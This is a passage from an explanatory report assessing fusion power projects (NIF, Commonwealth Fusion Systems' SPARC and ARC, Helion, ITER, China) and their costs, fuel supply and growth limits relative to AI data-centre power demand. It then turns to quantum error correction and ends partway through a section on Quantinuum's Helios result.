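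The National Ignition Facility's best shot so far came on April 7, 2025. The lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules (MJ) to the target and the fuel released 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). An earlier shot with the same target design released only 5 MJ, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and more accurate laser delivery. The Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) also attributes progress to a redesigned capsule. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from being heated too early. Researchers replaced a sharp-edged tungsten layer with one in which the concentration rises and falls gradually, so that less of the shell mixes into the fuel. Two shots with the new capsule released up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as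 the closest comparable shot with the old one.

NIF nevertheless uses far more energy than it produces. By the usual estimate, its lasers draw about 300 MJ of electricity per shot, so the record shot returned about 3% of what the facility took from the grid, and returned it as heat. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) proposes a rival design that would crush the fuel with pulses of electric current. Its designers want a whole-facility gain roughly 100 times NIF's, which would raise it above 1.

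More efficient lasers would help, since NIF was built to study fusion and nuclear weapons, not to save electricity. But if a laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, and a turbine turned 40% of the fusion heat back into electricity, the target gain would still have to reach 25 just to power the laser.

The facility would also have to fire far more often. The record shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, about enough to boil 20 litres of water. Matching ARC's 1.1 GW would take 128 such shots every second, each with a new, precisely made target. NIF takes hours to prepare a shot, and the beams damage its optics. In February 2026 its director reported that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). NIF has shown that a laboratory can make fusion fuel burn well, but it has done much less to show that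 anyone can build a power plant this way.

### SPARC and the case for magnets

Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the plasma. Physicists have built tokamaks for decades, but no tokamak has reached a gain of 1. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England came closest in 1997, with about 0.67. In 2023 it released 69 MJ in one experiment, more than any other machine has, at a gain of 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu note that the 2023 campaign wasn't intended to reach a high gain.

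How much a plasma fuses depends on its temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat. A longer holding time can make up for a lower density, but neither a longer holding time nor a higher density can make up for a plasma that is too cold. Stronger magnets help because they can hold a denser plasma. If the plasma pressure stays in proportion to the magnetic pressure, the fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. The company's main innovation is a magnet made from high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance in much stronger fields than older superconductors can. The company hopes this will let a small machine match the performance of a much larger one.

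SPARC, the demonstration tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Devens, Massachusetts, was about 80% complete in July 2026. The company raised another $1 billion that month (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). It plans to start operating SPARC in 2027, beginning with weak test plasmas and working up to a gain above 1. The designers are aiming for a gain of more than 10.

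*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written by the company's head of content, gives the reasons for its confidence. Engineers have tested 13 of the main magnets and found that they perform almost identically. Operators could also reach the target in more than one way. They could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in a fairly undemanding state, or use a weaker field with the plasma in a state that holds heat better at its edge. The people quoted all work for the company, but the argument is good. SPARC relies on a type of plasma that many laboratories have studied, and the magnets, which outside reviewers doubted most, have now passed their tests. SPARC seems likely to reach a gain above 1 within a year or two of starting up.

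The "net fusion energy" in Shankland's title refers to plasma gain. SPARC has no turbine, so it will use a large amount of electricity and generate none.

### What SPARC will leave untested

A successful SPARC would settle the most famous question about tokamaks. Several others would remain before ARC could run as a power plant.

Tritium supply may be the hardest problem. At full power ARC would burn about 60 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock, which comes mostly from a few heavy-water fission reactors. ARC will therefore depend on the tritium it breeds from lithium, and the margin is narrow. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, enough to make one replacement. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so designers add materials such as beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one hits them. The plant also has to extract the tritium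 from the lithium blanket and return it to the plasma with almost no losses. SPARC has no breeding blanket, and engineers are still preparing to test blankets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced a partnership with Kyoto Fusioneering in January 2026 to create a test facility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*.

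Another problem is neutron damage to the reactor walls. Fusion neutrons carry several times the energy of typical fission neutrons. They knock atoms out of place and create gas bubbles inside metals, making the metals swell and turn brittle. SPARC will run in pulses of about ten seconds, so its walls will receive a tiny fraction of the neutrons that ARC's would absorb in a year.

The short pulses also limit what researchers can learn from SPARC about heat exhaust. In the illustration above, 260 MW leaves the plasma through its edge, and the magnetic field steers much of it onto narrow strips of wall. SPARC will be useful for testing ways to spread this heat, but a component that survives a ten-second pulse may still fail within ten months of operation. SPARC will also provide data on disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes its confinement and dumps its energy on the walls. An experiment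 can stop for repairs after a bad disruption, but when a power plant stops, it loses income and its customer loses power.

All of this affects availability, the share of time a plant can run. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025), which describes another planned plant, assumes 84 days of maintenance every two years and an availability of 88%. That would be respectable for any power station, but nobody has operated a fusion plant long enough to check such an estimate. If ARC ran only half the time, it would average 200 MW.

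ARC has a fairly strong scientific basis on paper. The company published five peer-reviewed papers alongside its June announcement, written by 58 scientists, most of them at universities. The papers cover the plasma's performance and stability, exhaust and disruptions, and identify where SPARC's data should reduce the uncertainty. The chief engineer for ARC's conceptual design said the plant will work if the company builds it as intended. That may be true of the plasma, but the papers don't establish how long the walls will last or how much tritium the blanket will make.

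The company expects ARC to supply the grid in the early 2030s. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 MW, half of the plant's output, and the Italian energy company Eni later signed a contract worth more than $1 billion for power from the same plant. Both buyers own shares in the company. Since the engineers need SPARC's results to finish ARC's design, a delay to SPARC would probably delay ARC.

### How Helion's machine is meant to work

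Helion, based in Everett, Washington, aims to generate electricity without a steam turbine or high plasma gain. Its machine works in pulses. Capacitors, which store electric charge and release it quickly, send current through magnetic coils along a tube. The coils form a ring of plasma at each end and fire the two rings at each other. Currents inside each ring help hold it together, an arrangement physicists call a field-reversed configuration. The rings merge in the middle, and stronger coils squeeze them until the fuel fuses. The hot plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, and the changing field drives current through the coils to recharge the capacitors. Helion's *Contact us* page compares this to the regenerative braking of an electric car.

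Helion plans to use deuterium and helium-3 as its commercial fuel. These fuse into charged particles, which push on the magnetic field, whereas neutrons carry away most of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion. Fewer neutrons also means less damage to the machine. But helium-3 is extremely scarce, and the fuel must reach about 200 million degrees, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program*. Helion intends to make its own helium-3, partly by fusing deuterium with itself. Some deuterium will also fuse with itself in the main plasma, so the machine will still produce some neutrons.

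Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that recovering the energy put into each pulse greatly lowers the gain the machine needs. Suppose the capacitors send out 50 MJ in a pulse. If all of it ended up as heat and a turbine recovered 40%, fusion would have to add 75 MJ of heat for the turbine to refill the capacitors. If the coils instead return 90% directly, only 5 MJ is missing, and about 6 MJ of fusion energy would replace it at 80% conversion. So Helion could in principle sell electricity with a plasma gain well below 1. The reasoning is sound if the coils really do recover 90%.

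The drawback is that small losses can greatly reduce a plant's output. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, says that today's power electronics lose 5% to 10% of the electricity that passes through them, and that halving the losses could double a plant's output (UA.News, *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment*). If that is literally true, the margin is thin. Let G be the electricity that fusion adds after all other losses, and L the loss in the electronics. Halving the loss raises the output from G − L to G − L/2, which is double only if G is 1.5 times L. In that case, losses 50% higher than planned would leave no electricity to sell. Kirtley may have been speaking loosely, but a design that circulates a lot of energy to gain a little will always be sensitive to small losses.

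### Polaris, Orion and the Microsoft contract

Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, began operating in late 2024. It is 19 metres long, and its capacitors store more than 50 MJ, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. In January 2026 it became the first privately developed machine to produce measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, and its plasma reached 150 million degrees. POWER Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* quotes Ryan McBride, a University of Michigan plasma physicist who reviewed some of the diagnostic data and saw evidence for both results. A US Energy Department official also praised the data.

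These are real achievements, but neither is a measurement of energy gained or lost. The temperature is below the 200 million degrees that Helion's commercial fuel needs. Helion tested deuterium and tritium first because they fuse more easily.

Helion is building a power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. It signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from the plant by 2028, and began work on the site in July 2025. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the state's health department granted licences in June 2026 for radioactive materials and for radioactive emissions to the air. Helion also has an agreement with the steelmaker Nucor to develop a 500 MW plant.

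The promise for 2028 has since weakened. As late as December 2025, Helion's website said that Orion would produce at least 50 MW after an initial ramp-up. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company's page on the plant now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining the term. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said at a conference in Boston that summer, "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028." Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

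Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It isn't clear whether the plant has to deliver any electricity by then. A grid connection carries power both ways, and a plant still being tested draws power through it, so Helion might meet the deadline without supplying Microsoft with any electricity.

Helion has also changed the goal for its Polaris prototype, which it originally expected to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. It now wants Polaris to demonstrate electricity from fusion, and says that "net electricity" was poorly defined in the industry and caused confusion. This explanation is partly fair, since developers do differ on which equipment they count, but Helion could have kept the goal and published its own definition. It now proposes to show that some of the energy returning to the capacitors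 came from the expansion of the fusing plasma, which Polaris could do while losing most of the electricity it uses.

The change makes Orion riskier. If Polaris never produces net electricity, Orion will have to be both the first machine to do so and the first commercial plant.

Helion's news since September has mostly been about funding. That month it added $35 million to its latest funding round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). On October 22 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give Helion up to $175 million and Commonwealth Fusion Systems up to $85 million for research on power semiconductors. Helion would give a non-voting stake in return. Kirtley says the improved components will not be ready in time for Orion.

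### The dispute over Helion's physics

Two papers published in 2026 question whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he also said he was pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of producing electricity.

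*The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) argues that most of the energy used to compress the plasma goes into the strong magnetic field around it instead of heating the fuel. The machine has to supply and recover all of that energy in every pulse, so even a small percentage loss can exceed the energy fusion adds. The paper calculates that, at ordinary reaction rates, the plasma would have to hold its heat for more than 10 milliseconds if the peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Polaris's magnets exceed 15 tesla. A stronger field would shorten the time required, but the machine would have to circulate more energy and its coils would be under more stress.

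Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, and his colleagues criticised a different assumption, that the fuel nuclei would stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion expects this, and *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (Kirtley and Milroy, 2023) uses the assumption in its calculations. The temperature difference would be a great advantage because only the nuclei fuse, while the electrons take up part of the pressure that the magnets can contain and, when hot, radiate energy away as X-rays. Helium-3 makes the radiation worse because its nuclei carry twice the charge of hydrogen's. But collisions constantly pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, and Lackner and his colleagues found that the temperature difference probably wouldn't last in a working power plant.

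Helion replies that its pulses are fast enough to produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool, and that its circuits recover far more electricity than older estimates assumed. Helion's *Why we build* gives some evidence on the temperature difference, reporting that the nuclei in its previous prototype, Trenta, reached more than 8 kiloelectronvolts (about 90 million degrees) and the electrons just over 2. A power plant's plasma would have to be hotter and burn much more of its fuel, so this result doesn't answer Lackner directly.

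Meeting one of these criticisms makes the other harder for Helion to meet, because a short pulse helps to keep the electrons cool but a longer one gives more of the fuel time to fuse. Helion needs a pulse length that does both, and very efficient energy recovery. Polaris could show whether such a pulse length exists, through measurements of how much energy leaves the capacitors, how much returns, and how much of the returned energy comes from fusion. Neuhauser notes that Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors do. Until Helion releases those figures, ARC looks like the more credible plant despite its later date, because far more public evidence supports its plasma physics.

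### ITER and China

ITER, the largest fusion experiment, is a tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Its designers expect 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10, for several minutes at a time. It will not generate electricity. Under the schedule the project proposed in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Manufacturers are still making major parts. OKdiario reports that Europe has completed the first series-produced piece of the exhaust system. Engineers should learn a lot from ITER about long pulses and blankets that breed tritium, but on this schedule they will learn it too late for the first commercial plants.

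China also has a large state fusion programme. UA.News' *Proxima aims to be first to launch pilot fusion plant* names China Fusion Energy Co. among several Chinese developers with government support. The company started in 2025 with registered capital of about $2 billion. In January of that year EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, held a hot plasma for 1,066 seconds, though without the tritium that a power plant would burn. Engineers there are assembling BEST, a tokamak with much the same purpose as SPARC, and plan to finish it in 2027. They hope it will generate some electricity from fusion around 2030, but this could come well before any net electricity.

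## How fast fusion could grow after a first plant

If ARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' planned plant, opens on schedule and works, the grid will gain 400 MW and investors will learn that a fusion plant can sell electricity. Adding another 400 MW would still require a second plant on a new site and several more years of building. Fusion would matter to the AI industry as a whole only once companies were opening dozens of plants a year. According to NDTV Profit, the US Energy Department wants to scale fusion up in the mid-2030s, only a few years after ARC is due to open.

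### How quickly fusion might get cheaper

Economists describe how a technology gets cheaper by its experience rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative installed capacity doubles. If the first plant costs C₁ and the experience rate is r, then after n doublings:

cost = C₁ × (1 − r)ⁿ

If each doubling of the total number of plants built cuts the cost by a fraction r, halving the cost takes log 0.5 / log (1 − r) doublings. Small differences in r matter a great deal, because each doubling needs as many new plants as everyone has built so far.

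| Experience rate | Where the rate comes from | Doublings to halve the cost | Plants built by then, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fission plants; low estimate for fusion | 34 | 21 billion |
| 8% | High estimate for fusion | 8.3 | 320 |
| 12% | Onshore wind | 5.4 | 43 |
| 20% | Lithium-ion batteries | 3.1 | 9 |
| 23% | Solar modules | 2.7 | 6 |

Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the two fusion estimates in *Nature Energy* in March 2026. Nobody can measure fusion's experience rate yet, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Tang's team inferred it from three traits that help explain why some technologies get cheaper faster than others: the size of each unit, the complexity of the design and how much builders must customise it. Solar panels, for example, are small, simple and nearly the same everywhere, while fission plants are huge, complicated and usually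 adapted to the site.

The team asked fusion experts to rate future plants on these traits, then compared the ratings with those of technologies with recorded costs. Flanakin reports in *Is Fusion Finally Overcoming Its Challenges?* that the experts expected large units and a moderate need for customisation, and that almost all of them considered fusion extremely complex. That combination suggests a rate of 2% to 8%. Earlier cost projections had assumed 8% to 20%, according to Spider's Web's *Fuzja jądrowa to ślepa uliczka. Koniec marzeń o darmowej energii* (2026). Tang, in IET's *fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, describes the new range as the first for fusion based on evidence.

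The evidence is indirect, though. The estimate will be wrong if the three traits miss something specific to fusion that makes repeat plants cheaper or more expensive. The study also covers only magnetic and laser fusion, which excludes Helion's pulsed machine. The same method might well give that machine a higher rate, because at 50 MW it is much smaller than a typical power plant and a factory could perhaps make many identical copies.

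Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems rejected the findings a few days after they appeared. He complained to Reuters, in an interview Flanakin quotes, that the researchers had no connection with fusion and hadn't contacted anyone building a machine. He said his company had reduced the cost of every component, and that growth would depend on how fast companies could manufacture and install plants. He pointed out that France switched to nuclear power in two decades.

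The falling component costs are evidence in his favour. But magnets are more like a factory product than any other part of a tokamak, and the buildings, the turbine and the work on site may not get cheaper as quickly. France's nuclear programme supports his case on speed but not on cost. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study of the programme found that reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them.

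### What the early plants would cost

Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, gathered the cost assumptions in 56 studies of fusion plants published between 1975 and 2024. They drew 10,000 random combinations of construction and maintenance costs from the range in those studies. For each one they calculated the levelised cost, meaning the average price per megawatt-hour that would cover building and running the plant, including a 7% annual return on capital. The first magnetic plant comes out at about $207 per MWh. The tenth is far cheaper:

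| Type of fusion | Mean cost of the tenth plant, per MWh | Implied experience rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, such as ARC | $114.6 | 19.5% |
| Inertial, mostly lasers | $110.3 | 30% |
| Magneto-inertial, such as Helion's | $143.9 | 20.7% |

These are 2018 dollars, so today's prices would be roughly 30% higher.

The published designs depend heavily on costs falling as more plants are built. For magnetic fusion, the studies estimate that construction would cost an average of $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. The number of plants doubles about 3.3 times between the first and the tenth, so costs would have to fall by about a fifth with each doubling. At Tang's learning rates, the tenth plant would instead cost between $9,500 and $11,800 per kilowatt.

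The figures for inertial and magneto-inertial plants are less reliable. The literature has no first-plant costs for either type, so Böhnlein and colleagues assumed that a first inertial plant would cost 30% more than a first magnetic one, and a first magneto-inertial plant 50% more. The construction cost of the tenth magneto-inertial plant is based on two published estimates. None of the figures includes decommissioning or replacement parts, and neutron damage could make replacement parts a large expense.

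Böhnlein and colleagues consider the cost estimates too optimistic, since most come from people who were designing fusion plants. Two of them, Claudia Kemfert and Christian von Hirschhausen, are prominent critics of nuclear power, but the fusion specialists Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) aren't much more hopeful about the first plants. In *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, they report that industry studies estimate $150 to $200 per MWh in the 2030s, and $60 to $100 only after a lot of learning and expansion. They also warn that early estimates for large, novel projects tend to be too low. The United States cancelled one fusion experiment, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its builders badly underestimated how hard the parts would be to make.

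AI companies could afford these prices. At $270 per MWh, about the price of power from the first magnetic fusion plant in today's money, electricity for a 1 GW site would cost $2.4 billion a year instead of $526 million. The difference would add about 14% to OpenAI's apparent cost of $12.8 billion for a gigawatt of computing. A developer would probably pay it if it had no other way to get power. If gas turbines were available in the same year, the main reason to choose fusion would be to avoid their emissions.

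A plant also has to repay its investors. In August 2026, Dennis Whyte and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues published a framework for judging whether it can, described in MIT Sloan's *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026). The framework uses ten parameters, including how much power the machine produces for its size, how long its components last and the price of its electricity, to calculate an "economic Q". This is the ratio of the money a plant brings in to the money spent on it, and it must exceed 1.

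A rough example shows how much financing matters. A 400 MW plant at $12,592 per kilowatt costs $5 billion to build. If it runs 75% of the time and sells power at $100 per MWh, its revenue is $263 million a year, or $7.9 billion over 30 years, which is 1.6 times the construction cost. But an investor who wants a 7% annual return would value that revenue at only $3.3 billion on opening day, or 0.65 times the construction cost, before subtracting the costs of staff, maintenance and interest during construction.

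The framework can show a company which improvement would help its finances most, but it doesn't predict that any plant will pass the test. Lo expects fusion to get cheaper with practice, though "maybe not to the same degree" as genome sequencing, whose cost fell a millionfold in about 25 years. The comparison is generous to fusion, because laboratories could replace their sequencing machines every few years and run each one thousands of times. Whyte co-founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and he and Lo co-founded a firm that advises on fusion investment.

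### Building time and factories

The designs that Böhnlein and colleagues reviewed typically allow eight years to build a first magnetic plant and six for later ones. If ARC opened in 2033 and customers watched it for two years before ordering, the plants they ordered would open in about 2041. Customers might need to watch for longer, because some kinds of wear might take several years to appear. ARC will run in 15-minute pulses, according to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*, so its inner wall could heat up and cool down as many as 35,000 times a year.

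Companies can save time by starting the second and third plants before the first has run for long, but they risk building the same faults into all of them. They would also learn less from each doubling, since the experience rate depends on builders having time to apply lessons from earlier plants.

Fusion plants need parts that few factories make. Helion's machine depends on semiconductor switches that can handle enormous bursts of current. The company says only suppliers outside the United States make good enough switches, OKdiario reports. The Commerce Department's money would help set up automated production in Washington state over three years, according to UA.News. A supplier has little reason to build a large factory for such parts until it has orders for many plants, and customers are unlikely to order many plants until one has worked.

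### Lithium and tritium

Most deuterium–tritium plants would need lithium-6, a rare form of lithium, to breed their tritium. It makes up about 7.5% of natural lithium and turns into tritium far more readily than the rest because it more easily captures slow neutrons. Designers therefore usually want to enrich the lithium, raising the lithium-6 share to between 60% and 90%.

In *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment*, Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) calculate that a plant producing 1 GW of heat, slightly less than ARC, would use up about 100 kilograms of lithium a year. But the plant would need a stock of about 100 tonnes of lithium-6, because the blanket must be thick enough to catch the neutrons and the operator needs a second blanket ready while the first is being reprocessed. At $5,000 per kilogram, this stock would cost $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion they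 allow for the whole plant. Small amounts of lithium-6 now sell for about ten times as much per kilogram.

The only lithium enrichment process proven on an industrial scale uses mercury. Between 1953 and 1963, the American nuclear weapons programme used it to produce about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, roughly what a single fusion plant would need. The programme used 11,000 tonnes of mercury and lost about a tenth of it, which caused severe pollution. Few countries would now permit this process. Mercury is also scarce, since world production is about 2,000 tonnes a year, some 90% of it in China, and an international convention aims to end new production.

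Ward and colleagues think the problem can be solved. Researchers are working on enrichment with lasers, ring-shaped molecules called crown ethers, and microbes, though nobody has shown that any of these works at scale. Another option is a blanket of natural lithium. In one European design, enrichment to 60% raises tritium production by about 25%, so a natural blanket would have to make up the difference, perhaps with thinner walls that absorb fewer neutrons. Richard Pearson, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops breeding blankets and could profit from a solution. Export controls are another obstacle because lithium-6 is also used in nuclear weapons.

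Tritium also limits growth, because each new plant needs a starting supply before its own blanket produces any. Once there are more than a few plants, most of that supply will have to come from existing ones. Ward and colleagues put the necessary breeding ratio, the number of tritium nuclei produced for each one burned, at about 1.2, to allow for losses. The tritium left after those losses can start other plants.

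Suppose starting a plant takes 3 kilograms of tritium, a figure assumed here for illustration. ARC would burn about 60 kilograms a year. If it had 1 kilogram left over each year, less than 2% of what it burned, it could start a new plant every three years. If it had only 0.3 kilograms left over, it would need ten years. Small differences in the surplus would therefore greatly change how fast fusion could grow, and no one has yet run a breeding blanket in a power plant to see how large the surplus is.

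Helion's planned fuel would avoid the lithium problem entirely, but the company hasn't shown that it can produce enough helium-3 for a whole fleet.

### Growth compared with AI's demand

Ward and colleagues test these limits on a growth path that starts with ten commercial plants in 2050 and grows tenfold every decade. The number of plants would double every three years for 30 years, which is fast for heavy industry. Each plant produces about 1 GW of heat. They assume that about 20% of this heat reaches customers as electricity overall, while ARC's planned figures imply 36% when it is running.

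| Year | Plants | Electricity at 20% | Electricity at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 | 2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 2060 | 100 | 20 GW | 36 GW |
| 2070 | 1,000 | 200 GW | 360 GW |
| 2080 | 10,000 | 2,000 GW | 3,600 GW |

The start date follows the more ambitious national fusion strategies, which are slower than the companies' plans. Even if ten plants of ARC's size were running in 2037, the same growth would not bring the total to 7,500 until about 2066.

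That number matters because it would take 7,500 plants of 400 MW to supply the three terawatts that Masayoshi Son predicts AI data centres will demand in 2040. Today's demand is much smaller, but a single plant would still meet only a small share of it. Helion's 50 MW would be 0.17% of the 30 GW that all AI chips could draw at the end of 2025, and ARC's 400 MW would be 1.3%.

To reach three terawatts between the start of 2033 and the end of 2040, builders would have to open more than two ARC-sized plants every day. Ward and colleagues estimate that the world's fission industry can build about ten large plants a year. Money might not be the obstacle if Son is right about the rest of his forecast. At the optimistic tenth-plant price, the fleet would cost about $24 trillion in today's money, roughly five years of the $5 trillion a year that he expects AI to require, according to The Straits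 Times. But with present designs, the plants would also need some 750,000 tonnes of lithium-6. Son expects fusion to replace gas in about 2041, but one more year would barely change these numbers.

### The most favourable case

The fastest growth that any company has discussed is Helion's. In March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI was negotiating for an initial 12.5% of Helion's output, equivalent to 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. If OpenAI's share stayed at 12.5%, Helion's total output would be 40 GW in 2030 and 400 GW in 2035. According to BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi*, Helion would need 800 machines of 50 MW each by 2030 and another 7,200 in the following five years. The talks covered only the outline of a deal, and the companies had not chosen a site. Since Orion will not reach full power before 2029, 800 machines by 2030 is no longer realistic.

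A better upper estimate starts with one working machine in 2030. It assumes that Orion reaches its full 50 MW that year, Helion makes its successors in factories, and AI companies pay whatever the early machines cost. It also assumes that the number of machines doubles every year, whereas solar power took about two years to double in its fastest decade. In this scenario, Commonwealth Fusion Systems opens ARC by 2035 and nine more plants like it by 2040.

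| Growth of Helion's fleet | Helion in 2035 | Helion in 2040 | Total with ARC plants, 2035 | Total with ARC plants, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 32 machines, 1.6 GW | 1,024 machines, 51 GW | 2 GW | 55 GW |
| Doubling every two years | 6 machines, 0.3 GW | 32 machines, 1.6 GW | 0.7 GW | 5.6 GW |

Either way, fusion contributes very little by 2035. Two gigawatts is less than 1% of the data centre capacity that the International Energy Agency expects in 2030.

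The 55 GW in 2040 would be about half the capacity of today's American nuclear fleet, but it is very unlikely. Helion would have to install 512 machines in 2040 alone. Orion will have taken at least four years from groundbreaking to full power. If later sites took as long, customers would have to order most of those machines by 2036, when about 64 were running. Doubling every two years is already ambitious for a machine that has yet to produce net electricity, and would give a total of only about 6 GW.

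Costs could fall a lot in the faster version, since going from one machine to 1,024 takes ten doublings. If each doubling cut the cost per machine by 8%, the last machine would cost 57% less than the first. If each cut it by 20%, the last would cost 89% less. But even free electricity would let OpenAI buy only about 4% more computation, so the additional power would matter more to AI developers than the lower price.

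A young fusion industry would add less to AI progress the larger the AI industry is by then, even though enormous demand for power makes fusion look necessary. If AI's power supply stops growing at 120 GW in 2030 and only fusion can add to it, an extra 55 GW would increase computation by 46%. That is worth about 13 months of progress if chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. If the supply had instead reached Son's three terawatts before it stalled, the same 55 GW would add less than 2%, worth about three weeks.

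Both calculations assume that the same money could not have bought gas turbines, fission plants or solar farms with storage instead. If it could, the gain from fusion would be smaller.

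## Quantum computers: what has been achieved and what is promised

The claimed effects of quantum computing on AI progress depend on a machine that nobody has built. The computers with the best error-correction results have about a hundred qubits and get roughly one in a thousand two-qubit operations wrong. The calculations that chemists and code-breakers want to run take billions of operations, so errors on today's hardware would ruin them almost at once. Engineers hope to make such calculations possible with error correction, which has advanced a great deal in 2026.

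### Five achievements that headlines run together

The number of physical qubits is easy to report but is a poor measure of what a quantum computer can do, because extra qubits are of little use if they make too many errors. IBM unveiled a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, but the processor it now calls its most powerful has 120.

A machine can also perform a task beyond classical simulation, meaning that no ordinary computer can reproduce the result in a reasonable time. The task need not be useful, and researchers usually pick one that suits the machine. The achievement can be temporary. In 2019 a 53-qubit Google processor took 200 seconds to complete a task that, by the best estimate then available, would take a classical computer 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate applied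 to one particular algorithm, and that better algorithms cut the job to days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then to hours and minutes, and eventually produced better results than the quantum processor in less time.

Another kind of progress is storing a logical qubit. The machine keeps one protected unit of information intact for longer than an unprotected qubit would last, without calculating anything.

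To calculate, the machine must also operate on logical qubits without adding many errors. Some operations, called Clifford operations, are fairly easy to protect from errors, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any calculation that uses only these. To do anything a classical computer can't, a quantum computer needs at least one other kind of operation, usually the T gate. T gates and their equivalents are the "hard operations" in company and government targets.

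Nobody has done a useful fault-tolerant quantum calculation. Such a calculation would combine many logical qubits with a great many hard operations, and give an answer that somebody wants and can't get more cheaply by other means.

### How error correction works

The simplest classical method is to store three copies of a bit and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with a probability of 1%, the vote goes wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies it goes wrong about 0.001% of the time. A quantum computer can't use this method directly, because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state and measuring a qubit destroys the blend of 0 and 1. It uses a cycle of four steps instead:

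1. Encode. The machine spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical "data" qubits, so that no single one of them holds it.
2. Check. Additional "check" qubits interact with small groups of data qubits, and the machine measures only the check qubits. The results show whether the members of each group are still consistent with each other, but reveal nothing about the logical state. Some checks look for flips between 0 and 1. Others look for errors in the sign of an amplitude, which have no classical counterpart.
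3. Decode. A classical computer takes the pattern of failed checks and works out which errors most likely caused it. Different errors can produce the same pattern, so the decoder sometimes guesses wrong.
4. Correct. The machine reverses the errors. Often it doesn't touch the qubits at all, because the software can simply record that one has flipped and interpret later measurements accordingly.

The code distance, d, determines how many errors the code can handle. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two and distance 7 any three. A failure therefore takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors at about the same time, which gives the approximate rule:

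logical error rate ∝ (p / threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical parts. The threshold exists because the checks themselves introduce errors. A larger code raises the logical error rate if p is above the threshold, but if p is below it, each step in distance (from 3 to 5, say) divides the logical error rate by threshold/p. *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report* (Grassellino, 2026), a presentation to science advisers of the US Energy Department, gives a threshold of 0.8% for one efficient code, about the same as for the widely used surface code.

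Hardware that is only just below the threshold benefits little from larger codes. Increasing the code distance by ten steps cuts logical errors about a thousandfold if the physical error rate is half the threshold, and 60 billionfold if it is a twelfth.

### Quantinuum's result on Helios

Quantinuum builds quantum computers from ions, electrically charged atoms that it traps and moves with electric fields. Its Helios machine has 98 barium ions and can bring any two of them together to interact. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that Helios had stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million correction cycles.

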